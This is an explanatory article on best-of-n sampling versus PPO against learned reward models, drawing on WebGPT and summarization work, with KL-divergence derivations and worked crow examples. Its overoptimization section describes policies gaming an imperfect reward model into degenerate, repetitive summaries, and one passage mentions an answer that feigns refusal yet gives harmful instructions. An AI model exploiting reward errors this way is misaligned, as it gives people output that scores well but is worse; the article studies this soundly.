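# Best-of-n sampling versus reinforcement learning against a learned reward model

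## What are reward models, best-of-n sampling and PPO?

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are two ways of getting better answers from a language model by using a reward model, a second neural network that scores the quality of answers. Engineers train the reward model on human choices between pairs of answers. Best-of-n sampling draws several answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to retrain the language model so that each answer it gives tends to score higher.

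Both methods developed within reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first version of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against that reward model. Developers now also run reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. They use RLHF for tasks without such a check, where the reward has to be learned.

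### The policy and behavior cloning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation is called a *policy*, so a language model is a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, treats the prompt as the situation and the complete answer as the action.

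A model that has only been pretrained has learned to continue text, not to answer questions or use tools. The usual first step is *behavior cloning*, in which people carry out the task and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to do what they did. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, collected around 6,000 such demonstrations and trained versions of GPT-3 to issue the same search, click and quote commands as the demonstrators. The model at this stage, before any optimization against a reward model, is the *base policy*. Other papers call it the initial policy, the reference policy or the supervised baseline.

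In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that the training objective for imitation doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. It also rewards copying poor demonstrations along with good ones. Good demonstrations also take work to write, whereas most people can pick the better of two answers.

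### Learning a score from comparisons

The reward model relies on that last fact. Labelers see two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and the network learns from many of these comparisons to score a single answer. Engineers usually start from a language model and replace its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs one number.

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and the formula becomes:

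P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 88% when A leads by two points, and about 95% when it leads by three.

Lambert stresses that only the difference between two answers' scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score of 1.4 has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that their human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

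Training adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to the choices the labelers made. For each comparison, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so the correction is larger in the second case. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side. The labels are noisy. In the summarization data, two labelers looking at the same pair agreed only 72% of the time.

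### Two ways to use the same scores

Nakano and colleagues illustrate their browser with the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" Suppose the base policy produces four answers to it, and the reward model gives them these (invented) scores:

| Sampled answer | Score | Difference from the average of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: leave some food outside and wait | 0.2 | −0.3 |
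| B: feed them daily at one spot; gifts do happen, but rarely | 1.4 | +0.9 |
| C: crows cannot learn this | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| D: put out unsalted peanuts every morning | 0.9 | +0.4 |

Best-of-4 returns B to the user and discards the other three answers. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a person should prefer B to D about 62% of the time and B to C about 87% of the time. The policy's weights don't change, so if somebody asks the question again, the policy draws four new answers and the reward model scores those.

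The sampling and scoring must therefore be repeated for every query. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 samples, and at 64 each question requires 64 browsing sessions and 64 scorings before the user sees an answer. However, best-of-n needs no further training. Stiennon and colleagues note that it depends only on the order of the scores, so any change to the scores in the table that preserves their order, such as doubling them all, still selects B.

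Many papers call this procedure "rejection sampling", but "best-of-n" is clearer because "rejection sampling" also refers to two other procedures. In statistics, it means drawing candidates from a convenient distribution and accepting or rejecting each one by a rule designed so that the accepted draws follow a chosen target distribution. That procedure may reject many candidates before it accepts one, whereas best-of-n has no acceptance test and always returns the highest-scoring of its n answers, even if all of them are bad. Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for fine-tuning the model on the top-scoring answers.

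PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, puts the same four answers to a different use. No user ever receives them. They are practice material, and the algorithm runs through a cycle:

1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of training questions, and the reward model scores each one.
2. The algorithm compares each score with the score it expected. In PPO a further network, the value function, supplies the expectation; the average of 0.5 can stand in for it here.
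3. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of better-than-expected answers (B and D) become more probable, and those of worse-than-expected answers (A and C) less so, with larger adjustments for larger differences.
4. The changed policy writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

"Proximal" refers to a limit on the third step. Without it, a few lucky samples could change the weights a lot at once. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the batch began. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective that removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. If the band extends 20% either way, raising a good token's probability by 20% gives the full benefit, and raising it further adds nothing until the next batch.

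PPO requires extra computation only once, during training, but the amount can be large. Stiennon and colleagues trained their models with a million practice answers, and the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days. After training, the reward model can be switched off, and the retrained policy writes just one answer when a user asks about crows. Because the policy uses the same weights for every question, what it learned from the crow example also affects what it writes about pigeons, for better or worse.

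### KL divergence and the KL penalty

Both methods change how likely the model is to give each answer. Researchers usually measure the size of this change with the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the optimized policy from the base policy. This is the average, over many answers drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

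Take a case with just two possible answers. The base policy gives each 50%, and after optimization the first has 90% and the second 10%. The divergence is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

If the policy had not changed, both logarithms would be zero and so would the sum. If the optimized policy always gave the first answer, the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum from a 50–50 start. When the base policy gives the favored answer only 1% of the time, raising that to 90% produces a divergence of 3.8 nats, ten times as much as raising it from 50%. An optimizer that settles on answers the base policy almost never writes therefore produces a large divergence.

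PPO as used in RLHF charges for this movement. Instead of the bare score r, the algorithm maximizes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[ π_RL(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ]

where x is the question, y the answer, π_RL(y | x) the probability of the answer under the policy in training, and π_base(y | x) its probability under the base policy. The subtracted term is the *KL penalty*. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm in it is exactly the KL divergence. The coefficient β sets the price.

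Suppose training has made answer B ten times as probable as it was under the base policy. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in both of their main runs, the penalty is 0.12 and B's reward drops from 1.4 to 1.28, still the highest of the four. With β at 0.35, the largest value they list, the penalty is 0.81 and B's reward drops to 0.59. If answer D's probability has not changed, its reward stays at 0.9, which makes it the better target. A high β thus keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one answer.

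Small reductions in β can let the policy move much further from the base model. When Stiennon and colleagues lowered β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 in training against one of their reward models, the final policy's divergence from the base rose from 3.8 nats to 9.4 and then 19.0. They use the KL penalty partly to preserve variety in the answers, which helps the policy explore. The penalty also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, since nobody knows how reliable its scores are on other answers. PPO's clipping restrains each update relative to the recent policy, but many small updates can still add up to a large change, which only the KL penalty discourages. Best-of-n needs no such penalty because the choice of n already limits how far the selected answers can drift.

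### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

A reward model approximates human judgment imperfectly. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries by hand, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time. The model had learned to favor length more than the labelers who trained it did. Any method that strongly optimizes the score will also amplify that error.

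The *proxy reward* is the score being optimized, and the *gold reward* is the score that stands for true quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that nobody observes the gold reward in ordinary use. Measuring how good the answers really are requires paying people to compare them. To avoid this cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the gold standard. It labeled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, and it could later score as many optimized answers as they liked. Because the experiment treats the gold model's scores as true by definition, it measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from human judgment.

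*Overoptimization* means optimizing the proxy reward so far that the gold reward levels off or falls. Some writers use the word only for a fall. Aouad and colleagues define it that way at one point but elsewhere include plateaus. Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The comparison of best-of-n with PPO goes back to Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarization. They tried best-of-n, with n as high as 2,048, as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning that needs no training. They also measured how human preference changed with the strength of PPO optimization. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. When the two methods' summaries had equal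 average reward, labelers judged them similar in quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from the base model.

Their samples from an overoptimized policy illustrate the bad end of that curve. One Reddit user wrote, in effect, that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary keeps the gist of the post. It opens with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a run of question marks, some swearing and a plea for help. The other samples printed with it all have the same run of question marks, the same phrase "negatively effecting" and a similar plea at the end, whether the subject is a landlord, a roommate or a girlfriend.

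## What did WebGPT compare, and what did it find?

In the 2020 summarization experiments, labelers judged best-of-n and PPO about equal when their summaries had the same average reward. A year later, Nakano and colleagues compared the two methods on a longer task, in which a model has to look things up on the web before it writes, and found that best-of-n did better.

### A browser operated by text

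Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask about anything from science to current events. The models were versions of GPT-3 with 760 million (760M), 13 billion (13B) and 175 billion (175B) parameters.

At each step, the model receives a written summary containing the question, the passages it has quoted so far, its past actions, the text of the current page and the number of actions left. It responds with one command, which can send a query to Bing, click a link, scroll, go back, find a phrase on the page, or quote a passage and save it as a reference. Each step starts from a fresh context, so the model's only information about earlier steps is in the summary.

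The model browses until it issues an end command, reaches the limit on actions (100 in the evaluations) or has collected the maximum length of quotations. It then receives the question and its quotations and writes an answer that cites them. John Schulman, one of the paper's authors, said on the TalkRL podcast that the team treated browsing and writing together as a single reinforcement learning episode. Best-of-n therefore chooses among complete episodes, each with its own searches and sources.

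Nakano and colleagues removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the models couldn't copy answers from those sites. They also blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or its reference answer.

### What the human data consisted of

Demonstrators used a graphical version of the same browser and took about 15 minutes per question. Their roughly 6,000 demonstrations trained the base policy. In a second task, labelers made about 21,500 comparisons, which took around 10 minutes each. For each comparison, a labeler read two model-written answers to the same question, along with their references, and checked whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. The labeler then rated the answers on several criteria and gave an overall verdict. Labelers did no research of their own, because Nakano and colleagues thought such research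 would be difficult and subjective.

The team used only that verdict in training, reduced to better, worse or equal. They tried to use the other ratings too, but could not significantly improve the reward model with them. Schulman said on TalkRL that it was frustrating to find that a long labeling task ends up contributing one bit of information, and that this had happened in other projects too. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about the same as in the summarization data.

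The team initialized the reward models from the behavior-cloned models, trained them on about 16,000 of the comparisons, and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. The compared answers came from an ad hoc mixture of models, mostly 175B models, because the team reused comparisons it had collected for other purposes, such as tuning. The questions for behavior cloning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning did not overlap.

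### How PPO ran, and when it stopped

PPO started from the base policy. The reward model scored the answer at the end of each episode, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 applied at every token. Browsing made episodes resource-intensive, so after each full episode the policy wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations, which roughly doubled sample efficiency. One PPO iteration covered 65,536 outputs, each a command or a piece of text up to 64 tokens long, and took several hours.

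Nakano and colleagues used early stopping as well as the penalty. They set a budget for the KL divergence from the base policy, summed over each episode, and stopped according to the reward model's score within that budget. For the 175B model, they compared a couple of budgets using human evaluations and used the results to guide their choices for the smaller models.

| Model size | Epochs of behavior cloning | PPO iterations | KL divergence from the base policy, per episode |
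|---|---|---|---|
| 760M | 2 | 19 | 10.5 nats |
| 13B | 5 | 30 | 6.8 nats |
| 175B | 3 | 18 | about 12 nats |

A divergence of 12 nats means a typical episode from the PPO policy is e^12, or about 160,000, times as probable under that policy as under the base policy. With a coefficient of 0.02, the average penalty for that divergence is only 0.24 points of reward. The stopping rule probably did more than the penalty to keep the 175B policy near its starting point.

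The 175B comparison also has the fewest confounding differences of the three. The team put less effort into tuning the smaller models, and because of a bug, PPO at those sizes used a slightly different version of the reward model's weights than best-of-n did.

### The preference results

Human labelers compared answers from each optimized 175B system with single answers from the base policy. They preferred the best-of-64 answer 68% of the time and the PPO answer 58% of the time.

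Nakano and colleagues report no direct contest between best-of-64 and PPO, but the Bradley–Terry formula allows an estimate. Solved for the difference in scores, it converts each percentage into a lead over the base policy, in log-odds:

best-of-64: log(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75

PPO: log(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32

The gap between them is 0.43, and sigmoid(0.43) is about 0.61, so people should prefer best-of-64 to PPO about 61% of the time. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that a single strength per system can predict every matchup. If the two input percentages were off by up to three points in opposite directions, the figure could be anywhere from 54% to 67%.

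The team also combined the two methods by sampling several answers from the PPO policy and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers compared these answers with best-of-n answers from the base policy, using the same n for both. PPO had a small advantage when each policy gave a single answer, but it added little when n was 4, 16 or 64, depending on model size. Later work has looked for better ways to combine the two methods.

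For simplicity, Nakano and colleagues then left PPO out of their main systems, so the paper's two headline results come from behavior cloning plus best-of-64. Labelers preferred the 175B system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

PPO's margin over the base policy initially looked larger. The team then used human evaluations and reward model scores to tune the number of behavior cloning epochs and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The team reported that this tuning alone closed much of the gap, so a less carefully tuned baseline would have made PPO look more beneficial than it was. The reward model also influenced the base policy, because the team used its score to decide when to stop behavior cloning. That score usually kept improving after the ordinary validation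 loss had reached its minimum.

### A second reward model as judge

Human comparisons were too noisy and expensive to use in every experiment, so Nakano and colleagues trained a 175B-parameter "validation" reward model on a separate portion of the data. The original reward model picked the winning answer, and the validation model scored it.

The original model's score for the winner would be misleading, because an answer can win through a scoring error in its favor. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, analyze a related case in which a judge gives noisy scores, and point out that the highest score can rise with the number of candidates even when all are equally good. With 64 equally good answers and bell-curve noise, the top score would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations too high. A fresh, independent score of the winner removes this bias.

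A validation model is only partly independent of the first model, because it learns from the same kind of labels and may share some of its mistakes. Its predictions matched human preferences well for best-of-n up to 64, but Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too high at sufficiently large n. They also recommend using a validation model only when the policy has not been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. It could therefore estimate how best-of-n improves with n, but evaluating the PPO policy still required human judges.

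### Estimating best-of-n from one pool of answers

Running best-of-n many times and averaging the winners' validation scores is an obvious but inefficient way to estimate its quality. At n = 64, each repetition takes 64 browsing episodes and yields one score, and none of those episodes help to estimate best-of-16.

Nakano and colleagues instead draw one pool of N answers, with N at least as large as n, and average over every possible group of n answers within it. Nobody has to go through the groups one at a time. Sort the pool by the first reward model's score, from lowest to highest. The answer in position i wins a group if it belongs to the group and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The number of such groups is C(i − 1, n − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Dividing by the total number of groups gives the answer's weight:

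estimate = Σ (i = n to N) [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] × (validation score of answer i)

Take the four crow answers from earlier, with invented validation scores added. For N = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs.

| Answer | First model's score | Pairs it wins | Weight | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: crows cannot learn this | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| A: leave some food outside | 0.2 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.3 |
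| D: peanuts every morning | 0.9 | 2 | 2/6 | 1.1 |
| B: feed them daily at one spot | 1.4 | 3 | 3/6 | 0.8 |

The estimate for best-of-2 is (0.3 + 2 × 1.1 + 3 × 0.8) / 6, or 0.82. For the same four answers, the estimate is 0.45 for n = 1, 0.88 for n = 3 and 0.80 for n = 4. The first model's average score for the winner rises with each increase in n, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 1.40 at n = 4. The validation score falls between n = 3 and n = 4 because the two models rank B and D in opposite orders.

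The estimator is unbiased because every group of n answers in the pool is a fair draw from the policy. Its average over many pools therefore equals the true expected validation score of best-of-n. The groups overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of separately drawn groups. When n equals N, there is only one group, and the estimate is no better than the naive one.

Gao and colleagues later used the method to calculate proxy and gold scores at every intermediate n in their overoptimization experiments. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a paper on reward models that handle both images and text, applied it to pools of 64 answers with GPT-4o as the judge. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) used the same weights to estimate the expected highest reward among k samples.

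### Why 4, 16 and 64 answers?

A fixed amount of computation per question can go to a larger model or to more answers from a smaller one. Nakano and colleagues varied both, keeping the policy and the reward model the same size, and plotted the validation score against the computation needed, from 10^14 to 10^17 floating point operations. They chose their three main systems from the efficient combinations, those that no other combination beats with the same or less computation. The three were 760M with best-of-4, 13B with best-of-16 and 175B with best-of-64. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of answers, the 13B system uses about 70 times as much per question as the 760M system, and the 175B system uses about 54 times as much as the 13B system.

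Nakano and colleagues conclude that some best-of-n sampling is generally worth the compute, but too much is not. Their other results suggest why. Doubling the policy's parameters raised its validation score by roughly 0.09 points, although this trend was noisy. Increasing n from 1 to 64, or six doublings, raised human preference by 0.75 in log-odds, the unit of the reward score. That is about 0.125 points per doubling of n, somewhat more than the gain from doubling the policy's size.

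The gain from sampling more answers shrinks as n grows, however. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 1 answer to 2 raises the expected top score by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 32 to 64 raises it by only about 0.27 and takes 32 extra answers instead of one. At some point a larger model is a better use of the extra compute, particularly as it comes with a larger reward model.

### Unequal budgets

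The comparison between best-of-64 and PPO did not hold compute fixed. Best-of-64 could take up to 6,400 browsing actions per question across its 64 episodes, while the PPO policy could take at most 100 in its single episode. But PPO needed 18 training iterations of several hours each before answering questions. Nakano and colleagues list the extra attempts first among their possible explanations for the result, and they describe reinforcement learning as useful when compute for answering is more limited.

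When PPO and the base policy run the same number of episodes, PPO wins 58% to 42% with one episode each and adds little with 64 each. The 68% figure therefore combines the effects of choosing by reward and having 64 attempts to choose from.

A smaller n would bring the compute used by best-of-n closer to PPO's. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that even best-of-4 gave WebGPT a significant boost in human preference, and a rough calculation suggests that best-of-4 about equals PPO. If the gain in log-odds is proportional to the expected highest score among n draws from a normal distribution, the gain of 0.75 observed at n = 64 implies a gain of 0.33 at n = 4, almost the same as PPO's 0.32. On that estimate, training with PPO saved about three browsing episodes on every later question.

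## How far does best-of-n move a model?

Best-of-n sampling defines a policy of its own, the best-of-n policy, because someone who sees only the winning answers cannot tell whether they come from a selection step or a retrained model. A short calculation gives this policy's KL divergence from the base policy as a function of n alone, whereas researchers have to use samples to estimate the divergence for a model trained with PPO.

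### Deriving the formula

Give each possible answer a quantile u, the probability that a fresh answer from the base policy scores no higher. An answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base policy writes. Suppose for now that no two answers share a score and that each single answer has a negligible probability. The derivation then takes five steps:

1. The quantile of one random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout.
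2. The winner of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n.
3. The density of the winner's quantile is the derivative of u^n, or n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by n·u^(n−1).
4. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winning answers: log n + (n−1) × (average of log u).
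5. For the winner, −log u exceeds any value t with probability e^(−nt). That is an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so the average of log u is −1/n.

The result is

KL(best-of-n from base) = log n − (n−1)/n.

The multiplier in step 3 shows how strongly best-of-n favors the top answers. At n = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely as before, while one at the 90th percentile becomes about a twelfth as likely. Only the top 6% or so of answers become more likely, and half of the selected answers come from the top 1.1%.

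| n | KL divergence from the base policy (nats) | Chance that the winner outscores a fresh base answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The last column is n/(n+1) because a comparison uses n + 1 answers, n for best-of-n and one for the base policy. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so best-of-n has the top answer n times out of n + 1.

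The divergence grows slowly because of the logarithm. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, and matching the 12 nats of WebGPT's 175B PPO policy would take about 440,000 answers per question. The formula also doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. If a reward model gave every possible answer a fixed random score, best-of-64 would still move the policy by 3.17 nats, without making the answers any better.

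### An upper bound, not an equality

Several papers, including the 2020 summarization work and Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimization, treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound.

One counterexample to the formula is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the good answer becomes almost certain, and the divergence from the original model approaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps growing with n. It gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, where the true divergence is 0.46, and 3.17 nats at n = 64, where the true divergence is 0.69.

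The derivation fails here because it assumes that each answer sits at a single quantile. An answer with substantial probability covers a whole interval of quantiles, as wide as its probability. Sampling an answer is like drawing a number between 0 and 1 and returning the answer whose interval contains it, and best-of-n uses the highest of n such numbers. The exact probability of answer y is therefore

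π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

where F(y) is the probability that a base answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The highest of the n numbers does differ from a single draw by the full log n − (n−1)/n. But numbers within the same interval produce the same answer, so some of that difference never shows in the output.

Tied scores also limit the divergence. For a finite pool of answers, *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) gives the limit as log(M/k), where M is the number of answers in the pool and k is the number tied for the top score. If 100 of 1,000 equally likely answers share the top score, the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however large n is.

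How much this matters depends on the task. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats if no answer is more likely than about one in 800,000. Paragraph-length answers usually meet that condition easily, and a complete WebGPT episode is longer still because it includes the searches and quotations. Short factual answers do not meet it, and when Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

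The divergence can also rise in steps. In another of their examples, the model has five possible answers, of which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the divergence first levels off near log 4, or 1.39 nats, because best-of-n almost always returns the second-best answer. It rises again only when n nears 10,000 and the best answer begins to appear among the samples, and its final value is 9.2 nats.

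To replace the formula, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses one more piece of information, the probability ε that the base policy gives to the winning answer:

d(ε) = (1−ε)^n × [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] × log([1 − (1−ε)^n] / ε)

The factor (1−ε)^n is the chance that n fresh draws all miss this answer. For a very unlikely answer, the factor is close to 1 and the expression reduces to the old formula. For an answer that n draws would almost surely include, the second part dominates and is about log(1/ε), the divergence of a policy that always gives that answer. At n = 64, the estimate is 3.17 nats for a one-in-a-million answer, 2.29 for an answer with 10% probability and 0.69 for one with 50%.

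Averaging d(ε) over many winning answers gives the estimate for the policy. This estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that, on average, it also never falls below the true divergence. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. Earlier plots of reward against KL divergence therefore place best-of-n, if anything, too far from the base policy, so its real trade-off is at least as good as it appears in those plots.

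### No answer gains more than a factor of n

Since u is at most 1, the multiplier n·u^(n−1) is at most n. This limit also holds when there are ties or few possible answers, because best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. If the base policy writes an answer once in a million attempts, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, however high its score.

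A limit on KL divergence does not cap how much more likely a single answer can become, because the divergence is an average. A policy could give a 20% chance to an answer whose base probability was one in ten million, and otherwise behave like the base policy. Its divergence would be only 2.7 nats, less than the 3.17 of best-of-64, but that answer would be two million times as likely as before.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) covers both kinds of limit with one family of measures, the Rényi divergences. Each has an order α, and a higher order puts more weight on the answers whose probability grew most. For best-of-n, the bound at order α is log(n^α / (α(n−1)+1)) / (α−1). It approaches the familiar KL formula as α approaches 1, and it approaches log n, the logarithm of the largest possible multiplier, as α goes to infinity.

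### The policy that KL-penalized training aims for

The objective of KL-penalized PPO, the average score minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution, the exponentially tilted policy:

π_tilt(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π_tilt. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π_tilt, so π_tilt is optimal. PPO searches for this policy by adjusting weights and may stop well short of it.

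The tilted policy multiplies each answer's probability by an amount that depends on its score, whereas best-of-n uses its rank. In practice the two can be very similar. If the base policy can give only the four crow answers from earlier, each with probability 25%, best-of-4 and a tilt with β = 0.462 both have a divergence of 0.59 nats from the base policy.

| Answer | Score | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy |
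|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: feed them daily at one spot | 1.4 | 25% | 68.4% | 70.0% |
| D: peanuts every morning | 0.9 | 25% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| A: leave some food outside | 0.2 | 25% | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| C: crows cannot learn this | −0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The average score rises from 0.5 to 1.195 under best-of-4 and 1.197 under the tilted policy. The two policies' similarity depends on the scores being fairly evenly spread. If the reward model mistakenly gave B a score of 14, the probabilities in the best-of-4 column would not change, but the tilted policy with the same β would give B almost all the probability.

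Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out when best-of-n exactly matches the ideal policy. The score r must equal β(n−1) log u plus a constant, where u is the score's quantile, so that exp(r/β) is proportional to u^(n−1). Scores with this distribution cluster just below a maximum, with a long tail of bad answers below. Best-of-n is therefore always the ideal policy for *some* reward, namely log u with β = 1/(n−1), but that reward is usually a distorted version of the reward model's.

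The distortion matters less for very long answers. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) showed that the two policies become close as answers lengthen, assuming the model draws each token independently and the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to models in which each token depends on recent ones. In both results n grows exponentially with answer length, so neither shows how close best-of-64 comes on a real task.

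### How good is the trade-off?

Raising the score requires some KL divergence from the base policy. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate against the base policy for a given divergence. An answer wins if its score is higher, by any margin. The win rate is then the average quantile of the policy's answers, so the problem is the same as before with the quantile u in place of the score. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy by a constant times exp(c·u), where the allowed divergence determines c.

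Best-of-n almost matches this optimum. At n = 2 it wins 66.7% of the time, while the best possible policy with the same divergence wins 67.6%. That gap is the largest at any n, and at n = 64 it is below a thousandth of a percentage point. The theorem assumes continuous scores, which is reasonable for long answers. Gui and colleagues use the result to justify a training method that imitates best-of-n.

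KL divergence may be an unreliable measure of unwanted change, because policies at the same divergence can behave very differently. In one set of experiments, the trained models' answers varied greatly in length, but the estimated divergence did not reflect this.

Win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning answer is. In the Apple study *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that opens with a refusal but then supplies the harmful instructions anyway. It may beat an answer that supplies them directly, but it is still unsafe. They therefore studied the average score and derived its exact frontier, which is the highest average score any method can reach at each KL divergence.

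The tilted policy defines this frontier, and its gain in average score over the base policy is

gain = β × [KL(tilted from base) + KL(base from tilted)].

In the crow example, this is 0.462 × (0.59 + 0.92), or 0.70, which accounts for the rise from 0.5 to 1.2. The gain can be calculated from ordinary base answers, without first training the ideal policy. Weighting each answer by exp(r/β) makes the sample approximate the tilted policy, and repeating this for many values of β traces the whole frontier.

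Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, and responding safely to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 10,000 base answers per prompt. Best-of-n stayed on or near the frontier as n went from 1 to 10,000. PPO and two other training methods were well below the frontier at every divergence tested, even though the team searched widely for good settings and reported the best runs.

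This is stronger evidence for the usefulness of best-of-n than the win-rate theorem, because earlier theory had shown that best-of-n cannot exactly reach the frontier for average score at finite n, yet the gap turned out to be small. However, the experiments cover two fairly small models, and reaching the high end of the frontier required n of almost 10,000, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider impractical for deployment.

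### 98.5% by the reward model, 68% by people

Both optimality results concern the score being optimized. Gui and colleagues assume that the higher-scoring answer is better, and the Apple frontier measures gains with the same reward model used for selection. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat imperfect rewards separately and find that the loss in true quality depends exponentially on the reward model's error divided by β. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) also stress that how well best-of-n works depends critically on the quality of the proxy reward.

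In WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues), the best-of-64 answer should beat a fresh answer from the base policy 98.5% of the time according to the reward model's scores, or 64 times for every loss. But human labelers preferred it 68% of the time, about two wins for every loss.

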